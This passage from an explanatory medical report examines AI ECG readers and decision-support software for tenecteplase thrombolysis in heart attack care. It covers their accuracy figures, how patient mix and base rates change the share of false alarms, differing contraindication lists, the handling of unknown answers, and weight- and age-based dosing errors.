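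Staff had already activated the laboratory because of these patients' ECGs, so the AI would probably raise fewer false alarms among everyone with these conditions. An older ECG is often the quickest way to recognise a harmless variant or an old scar. Takotsubo syndrome is harder to recognise. Sharkey and colleagues note that no ECG feature reliably distinguishes it from a blocked artery. Doctors usually need an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, to tell them apart.

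A program can also mistake a blocked artery for a harmless variant. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, show the ECG of a 68-year-old woman with an occlusion. The ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria, and a conventional program labelled it early repolarisation, but Queen of Hearts scored it 0.93 out of 1.

### Aortic dissection

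The most dangerous mistake is to give a thrombolytic to a patient with an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Blood enters the tear and splits the layers of the wall. If the split reaches the opening of a coronary artery, it can block that artery and cause genuine ST elevation. An ECG reader could then correctly detect the blockage while the program recommended a potentially fatal drug. A thrombolytic can break down a clot that is limiting a leak from the aorta, and the patient may bleed into the chest or the sac around the heart. The drug also makes emergency surgery more dangerous.

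The warning signs of aortic dissection are sudden, tearing pain that may spread to the back, a weak pulse in one limb, a clear difference in blood pressure between the arms, or a new neurological problem. None of these appears on the ECG. Only one of the 2,523 patients in Sharkey and colleagues' study had a dissection, so a clinician may never have seen one in a patient with a STEMI alert. Queensland Health tells staff who suspect a dissection to leave the treatment pathway and call cardiology. A CT scan of the aorta can usually confirm or rule it out.

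An ultrasound of the heart may help if someone trained to do one is already present. The review *Enhancing ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Diagnosis and Management* recommends a brief scan for patients arriving at the catheter laboratory, partly to find other life-threatening conditions. A normal scan does not rule out a dissection.

### Choosing between the drug and PCI

A remote cardiologist can check the diagnosis and the choice of thrombolysis. According to *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a pooled analysis found that positive readings were more often correct when a specialist reviewed the ECG remotely than when ambulance crews read it alone. The crew should send the tracing itself, because a cardiologist who is told only that the computer detected STEMI cannot check the diagnosis.

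Clinicians can use the same call to get a realistic estimate of the time to PCI. At the experienced centres that Sharkey and colleagues studied, the median time from first medical contact to opening the artery was 108 minutes, including patients transferred from other hospitals. A quarter of patients waited more than 142 minutes. A team that quotes its usual time may therefore exceed the 120-minute limit for many patients.

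The clinician should not inject the drug while any of these applies:

- The tracing belongs to someone else or is too distorted to read.
- The clinician cannot find the changes that the program reports, and no specialist has confirmed them.
- The pain and ST elevation have gone by the second ECG.
- The symptoms suggest a dissection, or the patient has a severe headache or a new neurological problem.
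- The pain began more than 12 hours ago, or nobody can establish when it began.
- A catheter team can realistically open the artery within 120 minutes.

Some of these findings rule out thrombolysis, and others need a specialist's decision. On Queensland's form, an answer of "yes" or "unsure" in the thrombolysis part of the checklist leads to referral to an emergency consultant or interventional cardiologist.

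### How accurate the automatic readings are

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test detects. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test correctly clears. The test gives a false alarm for the rest.

Conventional rule-based programs can be very specific but miss many heart attacks. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on ambulance ECGs in which a program detected 58 of 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms among 100 other patients. For the STEMIs it missed, the program most often reported that the data quality was too poor or that the ECG was abnormal but unconfirmed. Either message could easily give a crew false reassurance.

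The table compares Queen of Hearts with other ways of reading the same ECGs. It also includes an earlier test by Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), reported in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model*.

| Study and patients | Reader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues: 2,222 patients with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina, 21.6% with an occlusion | Queen of Hearts | 80.6% | 6.3% |
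| | Two ECG experts | 73.0% | 4.3% |
| | STEMI criteria | 32.5% | 2.3% |
| Lindow and colleagues: 24,511 emergency patients with chest pain, 1.9% with an occlusion | Queen of Hearts | 52% | 1% |
| | Conventional program (Glasgow) | 32% | 2% |
| | STEMI criteria | 23% | 2% |
| Cooper and colleagues: 304 catheter laboratory activations, 61.2% with an occlusion | Queen of Hearts | 89.2% | 27.1% |
| | STEMI criteria | 68.3% | 48.3% |

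The AI's false-alarm rate ranges from 1% to 27%, mainly because the patients differed. Most of the Swedish patients without an occlusion had no heart attack, while all the Houston patients had looked ill enough for staff to call the catheter team. Sensitivity was low in Sweden because ambulance crews had already taken patients with the most obvious STEMIs straight to specialist care, so the emergency departments saw the harder cases. A remote ambulance service would see both the obvious and the harder cases.

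The researchers also had to decide what counted as an occlusion. All three teams used angiograms when available. For most Swedish heart attack patients without an angiogram, Lindow and colleagues relied on a large rise in troponin. Some arteries reopen before the angiogram, so every definition misclassifies some patients.

The definition of a false alarm matters even more for thrombolysis. Sharkey and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 79.7%, but they calculated specificity from only 133 patients with normal troponin. They left out 314 patients who had raised troponin but no blockage to explain it, including those with takotsubo syndrome. The AI reported an occlusion in 193 of these 314. If those reports count as false alarms, specificity falls to 51%. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor about to give a thrombolytic, since most of the excluded patients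 had no clot for it to dissolve.

Another American registry, of 1,032 activations, produced more favourable results. UTHealth Houston (2025) reports that Queen of Hearts raised sensitivity from 71% to 92% and cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9%. *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (Herman, Mumma and colleagues) adds that it correctly cleared 277 of 306 patients who had a false activation and no rise in blood markers. But the investigators ran the AI on stored ECGs after the event, so nobody knows whether doctors would have cancelled those activations. According to CRTonline, the investigators and an outside cardiologist both want prospective studies.

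Employees or shareholders of Powerful Medical co-wrote several of these papers, including the Swedish one. In the Swedish study, the company ran the software without knowing the diagnoses and had no part in classifying them, which limits bias. Independent groups have built similar tools. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes one that had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 at two new sites, compared with 0.80 for clinicians and 0.75 for commercial software.

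*Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of AI systems that read ECGs and found a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 96% for heart attacks of any kind. In the prospective studies alone, sensitivity was 66.2%, and fewer than half of the positive readings were correct. The mix of patients may explain part of the drop, because the systems missed many more heart attacks without ST elevation than with it. The reviewers judged half of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

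An AI ECG reader can also lose accuracy in a new country. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean product on 12,630 European emergency patients. The product scored 0.78 in one group and 0.84 in the other, while a single troponin test scored 0.94 and 0.93. Troponin is less useful for an immediate thrombolysis decision because a laboratory result often takes over an hour.

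### Chatbots and ECG images

Anyone with a phone can photograph an ECG and ask a general chatbot about it. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave the same 36 ECGs to emergency doctors, Queen of Hearts and two chatbots. Angiograms had shown an occlusion in 24 of the patients.

| Reader | Occlusions detected, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
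| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists (majority vote) | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency trainees (majority vote) | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (majority of five answers) | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 (majority of five answers) | 13 | 1 |

The group without an occlusion had 12 patients, so each false alarm changes the rate by 8 percentage points. It is more telling that both chatbots often changed their answer when the researchers resubmitted the same ECG. Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a doctor could not use the confidence score to spot errors.

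ChatGPT 5.0 did better in *ChatGPT-Assisted ECG Interpretation Can Help in the STEMI Activation Pathway*, a conference abstract from Portugal by Miranda, Gerardo and colleagues. On 176 ECGs, the model's sensitivity was 82.9% and its specificity 83.3%, and 96.9% of its positive answers were correct. But 86% of the patients had a severe narrowing that needed urgent treatment, so even a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 86% of the time.

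In *CardioBench*, ECG interpretation was the weakest task for general language models. The best ECG score was 20.15, compared with 51.68 for the best model on other heart images. Newer models may do better, but they need the same tests before anyone relies on them to choose a thrombolytic.

### The same test at 30% and 2%

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common the condition is. If p is the proportion of patients with an occlusion:

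```
false alarms = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)
true alarms  = sensitivity × p
false share  = false alarms / (false alarms + true alarms)
```

The table applies Herman and colleagues' sensitivity of 80.6% and specificity of 93.7% to 10,000 people. In a selected group with chest pain, 30% have an occlusion. If a hospital runs the program on everyone it monitors, the share with an occlusion might be 2%.

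| | Selected chest-pain group (30%) | Everyone monitored (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with an occlusion | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 2,418 | 161 |
| Missed occlusions | 582 | 39 |
| False alarms | 441 | 617 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 15% | 79% |

With the same software, most alarms are correct in the first column's group but false in the second's. In the Swedish study, 1.9% of patients had an occlusion, so its results can be used to check the second column. Queen of Hearts raised 480 alarms in that study, of which 237 (49%) were false. This share is lower than the 79% in the second column because specificity was higher in the study's patients, although the AI also missed nearly half of the occlusions. Everyone in the study had chest pain, so occlusions would probably be rarer among all monitored patients, and a larger share of alarms would be false.

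A false alarm that leads to an angiogram takes up staff time and exposes the patient to X-ray dye and a small risk of bleeding or stroke. If it leads to a thrombolytic instead, the patient faces the 1 in 100 risk of bleeding into the brain before anyone can discover that the artery was open.

If staff gave the drug after every alarm, and it saved the average of about 30 lives per 1,000 patients treated, it would save about 73 lives in the selected group and cause about 4 brain haemorrhages in patients with false alarms. Among everyone monitored, it would save about 5 lives and cause about 6 haemorrhages in people who could not benefit from it. The estimate is rough because people with false alarms may be younger and bleed less often, but it shows why a program connected to every monitor should not go directly from an alarm to a proposed dose.

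### Occlusions without ST elevation

The hardest decision arises when an AI reports an occlusion but the ST segment is not raised enough to count as STEMI. Such occlusions are common. Lindow and colleagues cite research in which 25% of patients diagnosed with a heart attack without ST elevation had a completely blocked artery. In *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction*, the first ECG was normal under a simple classification in 29.6% of confirmed occlusions, although no expert had reread the tracings.

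The evidence for thrombolysis comes mostly from patients with ST elevation, although not every trial required it. ISIS-2, a very large trial from the 1980s, accepted patients with any suspected heart attack. In a 1994 pooled analysis of the large early trials, thrombolytic drugs reduced deaths among patients with ST elevation or bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. They did not reduce deaths among patients with ST depression, so guidelines advise against the drugs for most of these patients.

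It is reasonable to argue that the early trials may have missed a real benefit for patients with ST depression and a blocked artery, because they could not identify which patients had a blockage. If a quarter did, and the drug saved 30 lives per 1,000 of them, the gain across the whole group would be only about 8 per 1,000, and haemorrhages among the other three-quarters could cancel it out. An AI that picked out the patients with occlusions might recover that benefit. These patients also tend to wait for an angiogram. Of the 243 Swedish patients whose occlusion Queen of Hearts detected, only 21 had one within 90 minutes.

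Some health services already act on this argument. WACHS's *Specialised Medication Guideline* (2026), which covers rural Western Australia, starts its tenecteplase pathway when the ECG shows an "acute coronary occlusion myocardial infarction" and staff have found no other cause. The term includes recognised patterns without ST elevation. Queensland Health is more cautious. Its form first requires ST elevation, and it lists one of those patterns, ST depression with peaked T waves, as a reason to consult a specialist before giving the drug.

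Both documents rely on patterns that a doctor can learn to see. An AI score may rely on features that clinicians at the bedside can't see, so they can't reliably check it by reading the ECG themselves. *A deep learning ECG model*, which describes an occlusion detector built with 540,372 emergency ECGs, calls for randomised trials partly because human oversight of this task is limited. No published trial appears to have randomised patients with an AI-detected occlusion and no ST elevation to thrombolysis or usual care.

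In the Swedish data, among patients who did not meet the STEMI criteria, the AI correctly detected 143 occlusions and raised 188 false alarms, so 57% of its alarms were wrong. An alarm is therefore enough to justify another ECG, extra leads on the patient's back and an urgent call about transfer, but not a thrombolytic on the AI's reading alone. If the patient is still in severe pain and the nearest catheter laboratory is five hours away, a cardiologist who has seen the tracing may reasonably decide to give the drug, knowing that no trial has tested that choice.

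## Checking for contraindications

Some conditions make a thrombolytic too dangerous even for a patient who has a blocked artery and is five hours from a catheter laboratory. Before the injection, someone has to check where the patient might bleed. An absolute contraindication normally rules the drug out, while a doctor weighs the risk from a relative one against the drug's benefit.

### The lists and where they differ

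The current American label for tenecteplase, Genentech's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (February 2025), gives a short list of contraindications and a longer list of conditions for the doctor to weigh. Guidelines divide similar conditions into absolute and relative contraindications. The table compares the label with the American guideline by Rao and colleagues, the European guideline as NHS Grampian reproduces it, and the March 2026 form from Queensland Health. An ischaemic stroke is one caused by a blocked artery. A patient meets a blood pressure criterion by exceeding either number.

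| Condition | American label | American guideline | European guideline | Queensland Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bleeding inside the skull | Contraindicated | Absolute | Absolute, as is any stroke of unknown origin | Absolute |
| Ischaemic stroke | Contraindicated within 3 months | Absolute within 3 months, relative if older | Absolute within 6 months | Absolute within 3 months, relative if older |
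| Brain tumour or malformed vessel | Contraindicated if it may increase bleeding | Absolute for malignant tumours and malformed vessels, relative for other abnormalities | Absolute | Same as the American guideline |
| Head injury | Contraindicated within 2 months if inside the skull | Absolute within 3 months if significant | Absolute within 1 month | Absolute within 3 months if significant |
| Brain or spinal surgery | Contraindicated within 2 months | Absolute within 2 months | Absolute within 1 month, as major surgery | Relative within 3 weeks, as major surgery |
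| Other major surgery | Weigh if recent | Relative within 3 weeks | Absolute within 1 month | Relative within 3 weeks |
| Active bleeding | Contraindicated if internal | Absolute | Absolute for bleeding from the gut within 1 month | Absolute |
| Bleeding disorder | Contraindicated | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute |
| High blood pressure | Contraindicated if severe and uncontrolled; weigh above 175/110 | Absolute if above 180/110 despite treatment; relative if above 180/110 on arrival | Relative if above 180/110 despite treatment | Relative if above 180/110 at any stage of care |
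| Anticoagulant | Weigh | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Pregnancy | Weigh | Relative | Relative, and for 1 week after birth | Relative, and for 6 weeks after birth |
| Prolonged resuscitation | Not listed | Relative after 10 minutes | Relative, with no time given | Relative after 10 minutes |

The Australian national list, the Heart Foundation's *Contraindications for fibrinolysis*, is almost the same as the American guideline's, but it includes high blood pressure only as a relative contraindication.

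These differences can change a patient's treatment. An ischaemic stroke four months ago is an absolute contraindication in the European guideline and a relative one in the American one. A hip replacement 25 days ago is also an absolute contraindication in the European guideline but falls outside the American guideline's three-week limit. Trials of thrombolytics generally excluded such patients, so the exact limits rest largely on judgement. Rao and colleagues describe their list as advisory and possibly incomplete.

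Contraindication lists differ, so a program has to name the list and version it used. A program built only from the American label would not check for prolonged resuscitation or for aortic dissection, which the guidelines treat as an absolute contraindication. A program built from an older list might not check for antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease, which can cause small bleeds in the brain and is now on Queensland Health's list. No program can fully encode the American label's last item, which covers any other condition in which bleeding would be a significant hazard or especially hard to manage.

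### Why each condition matters

Most of the absolute contraindications concern the brain, because the skull leaves little room for blood to collect and doctors can't press on the bleeding vessel to stop it. If a patient has bled in the brain before, the weak vessel or the disease that damaged it may still be present. After an ischaemic stroke, blood can leak through damaged vessels into the injured tissue for weeks. Tumours and malformations often contain vessels that rupture easily.

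The American guideline treats an ischaemic stroke within the past three months as a contraindication, but makes an exception for one that began within the past 4.5 hours, since a thrombolytic may be the treatment for that stroke. A program that records only whether the patient has had a stroke within three months can't apply the exception. It also shouldn't choose a dose for a patient who falls under the exception, because the stroke and heart attack regimens differ.

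Thrombolytics break down clots, including those that hold damaged vessels closed while they heal after a head injury or an operation. Active bleeding is a more obvious danger because the drug breaks down the clots that would limit it. In a patient with a bleeding disorder, minor bleeding may become severe.

High blood pressure, which strains the small arteries of the brain, is one of the few contraindications that staff can treat on the spot, so the exact wording of a guideline matters. Suppose a patient's pressure falls from 195/105 in the ambulance to 165/90 after treatment. The absolute contraindication in the American guideline no longer applies, because the pressure responded. The relative contraindication still applies, because it concerns the pressure on arrival, and Queensland Health counts a high reading at any stage. A program that checked only the latest reading would miss both.

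Anticoagulants slow the formation of new clots while the thrombolytic dissolves existing ones. Queensland Health's question about anticoagulants also covers ticagrelor, a strong antiplatelet drug. Prolonged resuscitation matters because chest compressions can break ribs and tear internal organs, and these injuries may not be visible.

In pregnancy, the main concern is bleeding from the womb or placenta. Genentech has no data on tenecteplase in pregnant women. A few case reports on related drugs have not identified an increase in major birth defects. The tenecteplase label advises doctors not to withhold life-sustaining treatment from a pregnant woman out of concern for the fetus, so a program that automatically refused a dose would conflict with it.

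### Where the answers come from

Of the 21 items in the American guideline, a bedside monitor can help only with the two that concern current blood pressure.

| Source | What it can answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Blood pressure now, and earlier readings if it stored them | A badly fitting cuff gives a false reading; the monitor may not know whether staff have treated the pressure |
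| Medical record | Earlier stroke or brain haemorrhage, known tumour, surgery, bleeding disorder, prescribed anticoagulants | Another hospital holds the entry, or nobody has made the diagnosis |
| Patient, family or ambulance crew | A recent fall, black stools, the last anticoagulant dose, possible pregnancy, length of resuscitation | The patient is confused or unconscious, or doesn't recognise the medical term |
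| Examination and tests | Bruising of the head or face, recent puncture sites, pregnancy, signs of a new stroke | Clothing or a dressing hides the sign, or the result comes too late |

Some of the most urgent information is too recent to be in any record. For example, a patient who fell last week may not have seen a doctor. Genentech's *Support & Resources* lists red, black or tarry stools among the signs of bleeding that patients should report after treatment. Before treatment, such stools may mean that an ulcer is already bleeding, but a patient may not mention them unless asked.

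If a patient takes an anticoagulant, staff need to know its name, its strength and the time of the last dose, but only the name and strength are likely to be in the record.

### Yes, no and unknown

The three-value rule for patient data ("yes", "no" or "unknown") matters most for contraindications. An item counts as "no" only if someone has checked and ruled it out as far as possible. An empty field or a search that returned nothing counts as "unknown". A program could handle the answers like this:

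```
if any absolute item is "yes":
    do not propose a dose
    show the item and advise urgent specialist contact
else if any item is "unknown":
    do not report the patient as clear
    show the unanswered questions
    show any relative items that are "yes"
else if any relative item is "yes":
    show the items for a doctor to weigh
else:
    report "all listed questions answered no"
```

The last message is narrower and more accurate than "no contraindications found". It should include the source and time of each answer, because "no, patient asked at 14:05" is much better evidence than "no entry, record last updated in March".

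A blank entry lowers the chance of a problem but does not rule it out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 heart attack patients take an anticoagulant and the record lists it for 80 of them. The other 920 patients have no entry, and 20 of them, about 2%, take the drug. If the program treated every blank as "no", it would pass all 20 without a warning.

Reading "unknown" as "yes" would also be a mistake, because the program would then almost always rule out the drug for an unconscious patient who arrives alone, about whom a dozen questions may be unanswered. The program should direct staff to the quickest way to get each answer and let a doctor decide what to do about the questions that remain.

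### A prescription from another hospital

Consider a 71-year-old woman who weighs 68 kg and arrives at a small rural hospital with a STEMI. The nearest catheter laboratory is almost four hours away. Three weeks earlier, a hospital in another region diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and prescribed the anticoagulant apixaban. The two hospitals do not share records. The rural hospital's list of her medicines is four months old and contains only a blood pressure tablet and a diabetes drug.

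The program searches the patient's medication list for anticoagulants and finds none. Her blood pressure is 150/85, and the local record shows no stroke or brain haemorrhage. The screen shows "no contraindications found" above a dose of tenecteplase. The search worked correctly, but it established only that one out-of-date list contained no anticoagulants.

A nurse asks a patient whether she takes a blood thinner. The patient says no, because she knows her apixaban as a "heart rhythm tablet". A better question is whether any doctor or hospital has given her new medicines recently, and whether anyone has the boxes. Her daughter has the boxes in her handbag, and the patient took her last tablet at seven that morning, five hours earlier.

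The missing entry could have caused more than one mistake. Queensland Health tells staff to omit enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant usually given with tenecteplase, if the patient takes warfarin or a newer drug such as apixaban. Without that information, the form would recommend 51 mg of enoxaparin for her age and weight (0.75 mg per kilogram) on top of the apixaban. The missing diagnosis also matters because Genentech warns that a thrombolytic can increase the risk of clots travelling elsewhere in the body when a patient is likely to have a clot in the left side of the heart, as some people with atrial fibrillation do.

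A blood test may not show in time whether a patient has taken an anticoagulant, and a routine clotting test can look normal in someone taking apixaban. Staff who want a sample should take it before injecting tenecteplase, because the drug stays active in the tube and can break down fibrinogen, a clotting protein, which makes later results unreliable.

With the three-value rule, the first screen would have read "anticoagulant: unknown; local list four months old; ask about medicines from other hospitals". Once the nurse entered the apixaban, the answer would have changed to "yes" and the case would have gone to a doctor. The thrombolytic might still have been the right choice, but the doctor would have made that choice knowing about the apixaban.

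### How checklists assign the questions

Designers of paper forms have to solve the same problem without a database. Queensland Health's form requires an answer to every question. Two questions establish the diagnosis, and four can exclude the patient from the pathway. One of those four is whether the patient could walk and manage personal care unaided before the heart attack. Seven more cover absolute contraindications to thrombolysis, and 14 cover relative ones. One of the seven absolute contraindications is that the patient can have PCI, the better treatment, within 120 minutes.

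At ten seconds each, the 27 questions would take four and a half minutes, almost half of NHS Grampian's 10-minute target. Software could save some of that time by showing what the patient's record contains while staff ask about the rest. Filling every blank with "no" would save more time, but nobody would have checked those answers.

Staff who are unsure of an answer have to seek an urgent consultation, but the form has columns only for "yes" and "no". A nurse who doesn't know whether the patient has had a stroke may therefore tick "no" to keep going. An electronic version could add an "unsure" button.

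In rural Western Australia, WACHS tells staff to proceed with thrombolysis if every answer on its checklist is "no". If any answer is "yes", a senior emergency doctor, with or without a cardiologist, weighs thrombolysis against transfer. The guideline gives no separate instruction for an unknown answer. It calls for an interpreter when staff and patient do not share a language. Without one, a patient may answer "no" because they did not understand the question.

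NHS Grampian requires a call to a coronary care unit, so two people share the check for contraindications. The person at the bedside asks the questions and a specialist hears the answers, so both can consider any uncertain answer. The specialist still depends on what the caller asked, so it helps if the caller reads out the unanswered questions as well as the positive findings.

None of these documents gives figures for how often staff complete the questions, how many contraindications they miss or whether patients do better as a result. The trials of prehospital thrombolysis did not compare checklists either. Written rules also do not guarantee compliance, since some of the brain haemorrhages in the STREAM-2 trial followed protocol breaches.

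A hospital can gather its own evidence by comparing the answers on each form with what the ward team learns over the next day. If the team finds that a patient was taking an anticoagulant but the answer on the form was "no", the hospital should count an error even if the patient never bled. It should also check patients who did not get the thrombolytic, because recording a contraindication by mistake can be as harmful as missing one.

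### Weighing a relative contraindication when PCI is hours away

Rao and colleagues recommend transfer for PCI when a patient has a contraindication to thrombolysis. The Heart Foundation advises transfer for anyone with an absolute contraindication, but for a relative one it asks doctors to weigh the risks and benefits. That decision depends heavily on how soon the patient could have PCI.

A rough calculation shows why. The average benefit of early thrombolysis, about 30 lives saved per 1,000 patients, already allows for deaths from the usual 10 or so brain haemorrhages. If r is the number of haemorrhages per 1,000 patients with a particular contraindication, and f is the share that are fatal:

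```
net lives saved per 1,000 = 30 − f × (r − 10)
```

Suppose that half of the haemorrhages are fatal.

| Brain haemorrhages per 1,000 | Extra deaths from bleeding | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 45 | −15 |

When no other treatment is available, the drug still prevents more deaths than it causes at three times the usual rate of haemorrhage, and causes as many as it prevents at seven times. If late PCI would save 20 lives per 1,000, the drug is better only when it causes fewer than 30 haemorrhages per 1,000. The same patient could therefore reasonably receive the drug on an island with no flights that night, but be sent for PCI from a town with a helicopter waiting.

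The formula leaves out disability in people who survive a brain haemorrhage, which should make doctors more cautious. It also uses an average benefit, although a patient with a large, recent heart attack has more to gain than one whose pain began ten hours ago. The biggest difficulty is that nobody has a reliable value of r for most patients, and certainly not for someone with two or three relative contraindications, so a program that displayed the result to one decimal place would make a guess look precise.

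Software that blocks the drug whenever it finds a relative contraindication can also cause deaths. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with no access to PCI, 300 have a relative contraindication that triples their risk of brain haemorrhage. Refusing the drug to all 300 would prevent about 9 haemorrhages, but about 6 more patients would die overall. A brain haemorrhage after an injection leads to an incident report, but the hospital might never connect the extra deaths with the software, because death from an untreated heart attack looks like the natural course of the disease.

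Genentech's label includes advanced age among the conditions to weigh, so a program that stopped for every item on the label would stop for a large share of heart attack patients. Staff would soon learn to click past the warnings, including those for serious conditions such as a brain tumour.

A relative contraindication should stop the automatic recommendation and refer the case to a doctor, who can still approve the drug. An absolute contraindication calls for a much stronger barrier, such as requiring a senior specialist's agreement. Even then, the program needs a way to correct wrong entries, because a patient whose record mistakenly includes another person's brain haemorrhage could otherwise be denied the drug.

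### What an override should record

An override is a decision to proceed despite the program's warning. The record should let another doctor see what the decision-maker knew at the time:

- the contraindication, how staff learned of it, and the version of the list
- the estimated time to PCI and when someone last checked it
- the reason for choosing the drug, and any change to the other treatment
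- who decided, who advised and when
- what staff told the patient, and whether the patient agreed
- any questions still unanswered at the time of injection

For the woman taking apixaban, a useful entry might read: "Apixaban, last dose 07:00, box seen. PCI 230 minutes away, confirmed 12:10. Large front-wall infarct, pain for 90 minutes. Cardiologist advises tenecteplase, no enoxaparin. Patient told of higher bleeding risk and agrees." Choosing an option such as "clinical judgement" from a menu would be quicker, but a reviewer could not then tell whether the doctor had considered the apixaban or missed it.

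The program can fill in the times, the version of the contraindication list and the answers already given, so the doctor has only one or two sentences to dictate. The contraindication and the name of the person accepting the risk must be recorded before anyone gives the drug, because entering them is also the last prompt to reconsider. The program should not delay the injection while someone completes the rest of the record.

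## Checking the dose, the drug and the syringe

Once a doctor has decided to give tenecteplase, staff read the dose from one row of a table and inject it over about ten seconds. Before the injection, they can use the wrong table, open the wrong kit or draw up the wrong volume. They cannot remove the drug once they have injected it.

### The weight table

Genentech's American label and the MHRA's British *Summary of Product Characteristics* give the same doses for a heart attack. The dissolved powder makes a solution of 5 mg per millilitre, and each milligram contains 200 units.

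| Body weight | Milligrams | Units | Millilitres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 kg | 30 | 6,000 | 6 |
| 60 to below 70 kg | 35 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 70 to below 80 kg | 40 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 80 to below 90 kg | 45 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 90 kg and above | 50 | 10,000 | 10 |

The volume of tenecteplase in millilitres always equals the dose in thousands of units, so staff can quickly check one against the other. For example, a 45 mg dose is 9,000 units in 9 mL, so "45 mg, 4.5 mL" is inconsistent. The MHRA warns that tenecteplase units are not comparable with those of other thrombolytics, so staff cannot convert reteplase's 10 units into a tenecteplase dose.

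The bands are based on early trials that gave fixed doses. In one of them, TIMI 10B, blood flowed normally through the artery after 90 minutes in 54% of patients on 30 mg, 63% on 40 mg and 66% on 50 mg, according to *Tenecteplase prescribing information*, an older copy of the American label. Together with bleeding data from another 3,235 patients, these results suggested that 0.5 to 0.6 mg per kilogram balanced flow against bleeding better than a fixed dose.

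The table keeps doses within that range for patients between 50 and 100 kg, but not for lighter or heavier patients. A 40 kg woman receives 0.75 mg per kilogram, while a 130 kg man receives 0.38. The lightest patients, who already bleed more easily, therefore get the most drug for their weight.

Hospitals can introduce errors when they copy the table. The dosing sheet of Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, has rows for "60 to less than 69" and "70 to less than 79". A patient who weighs 69 kg fits neither row. This gap is much wider than the one in Allina Health's table.

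### One patient, four different doses

Consider a man of 72 who weighs 82 kg. His dose depends on which rule the program applies.

| Rule | Dose | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, half doses starting at 75 | 45 mg | 9 mL |
| Heart attack, half doses starting at 70 | 22.5 mg | 4.5 mL |
| Stroke, 0.25 mg per kilogram up to 25 mg | 20.5 mg | 4.1 mL |
| Stroke, table in the American label | 22.5 mg | 4.5 mL |
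| Flat default of 50 mg | 50 mg | 10 mL |

The European guideline suggests half a dose only for patients over 75, so he would receive the full 45 mg under it. *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025* (Brieger, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) recommends half the standard dose from the age of 70. This is a strong recommendation, based on evidence of moderate certainty.

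Neither product label halves the dose for age. The MHRA advises caution from age 75 and refers the reader to trial results, while Genentech lists advanced age among the conditions to weigh. A program built only from the labels would therefore recommend 45 mg for this man in both Sydney and London.

*Tenecteplase (TNKase®) for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Park and Tanprayoon, 2025), teaching material from a New York hospital, prints the stroke formula directly below the heart attack doses. The American label instead uses weight bands for stroke, and the dose in each band is exactly half the heart attack dose. This man's Australian heart attack dose and his American stroke dose are therefore both 22.5 mg.

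This coincidence can defeat a check. Suppose a hospital uses full doses up to age 75 and a doctor opens the stroke protocol by mistake. The screen shows 22.5 mg. A nurse who looks up 82 kg in the stroke table finds 22.5 mg and confirms it, and a colleague who trained in Australia recognises it as the half dose for a heart attack. Both accept the number, so the patient gets half the dose the hospital intended.

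The wrong protocol can do harm even when the dose is right. Heart attack patients receive aspirin and heparin along with tenecteplase. For stroke patients, Genentech notes that nobody has investigated giving these drugs with tenecteplase in the first 24 hours, so a stroke protocol may withhold them. A heart attack patient treated under that protocol could get the right dose of tenecteplase without the drugs that stop the clot re-forming.

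The 50 mg dose is correct for anyone weighing 90 kg or more. This man would get it only because of a default, such as the one triggered by the empty weight field described earlier. It is 11% more than his full dose but 122% more than his half dose, so the same fault matters more in a hospital that starts half dosing at age 70.

A milligram figure alone cannot show which of these rules produced it. The display has to name the indication, the guideline and the version as well:

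```
Tenecteplase 22.5 mg = 4.5 mL at 5 mg/mL, one bolus
Indication:  heart attack (STEMI)
Rule:        half dose from age 70, ALREADY HALVED
Source:      Australian guideline 2025, local version 3
Patient:     72 years; 82 kg, weighed at 14:02
```

"Already halved" is there because a doctor who knows the rule may apply it again and give 11.25 mg.

### The evidence for halving the dose

Half dosing began as a safety measure partway through STREAM, the trial that compared early thrombolysis with transfer for PCI. The investigators first gave everyone a full dose, but MHRA records that 3 of the first 37 patients aged 75 or over in the thrombolysis group had a brain haemorrhage. The investigators then halved the dose for that age group, and none of the next 97 patients had one.

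If the dose made no difference, the chance of all three haemorrhages falling among the first 37 of these 134 patients would be about 2%. This figure overstates the evidence that halving the dose helped, because the investigators halved it in response to those haemorrhages. A cluster that prompts a change is often partly due to chance, so fewer cases tend to follow even without the change. The 95% confidence intervals for the haemorrhage rate also overlap, at 1.7% to 21.9% before the change and 0% to 3.7% after it.

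The smaller dose was not clearly less effective. Before the change, 11 of the 37 patients (30%) died or had shock, heart failure or another heart attack, compared with 25 of the 97 (26%) after it. With so few patients, a moderate loss of benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

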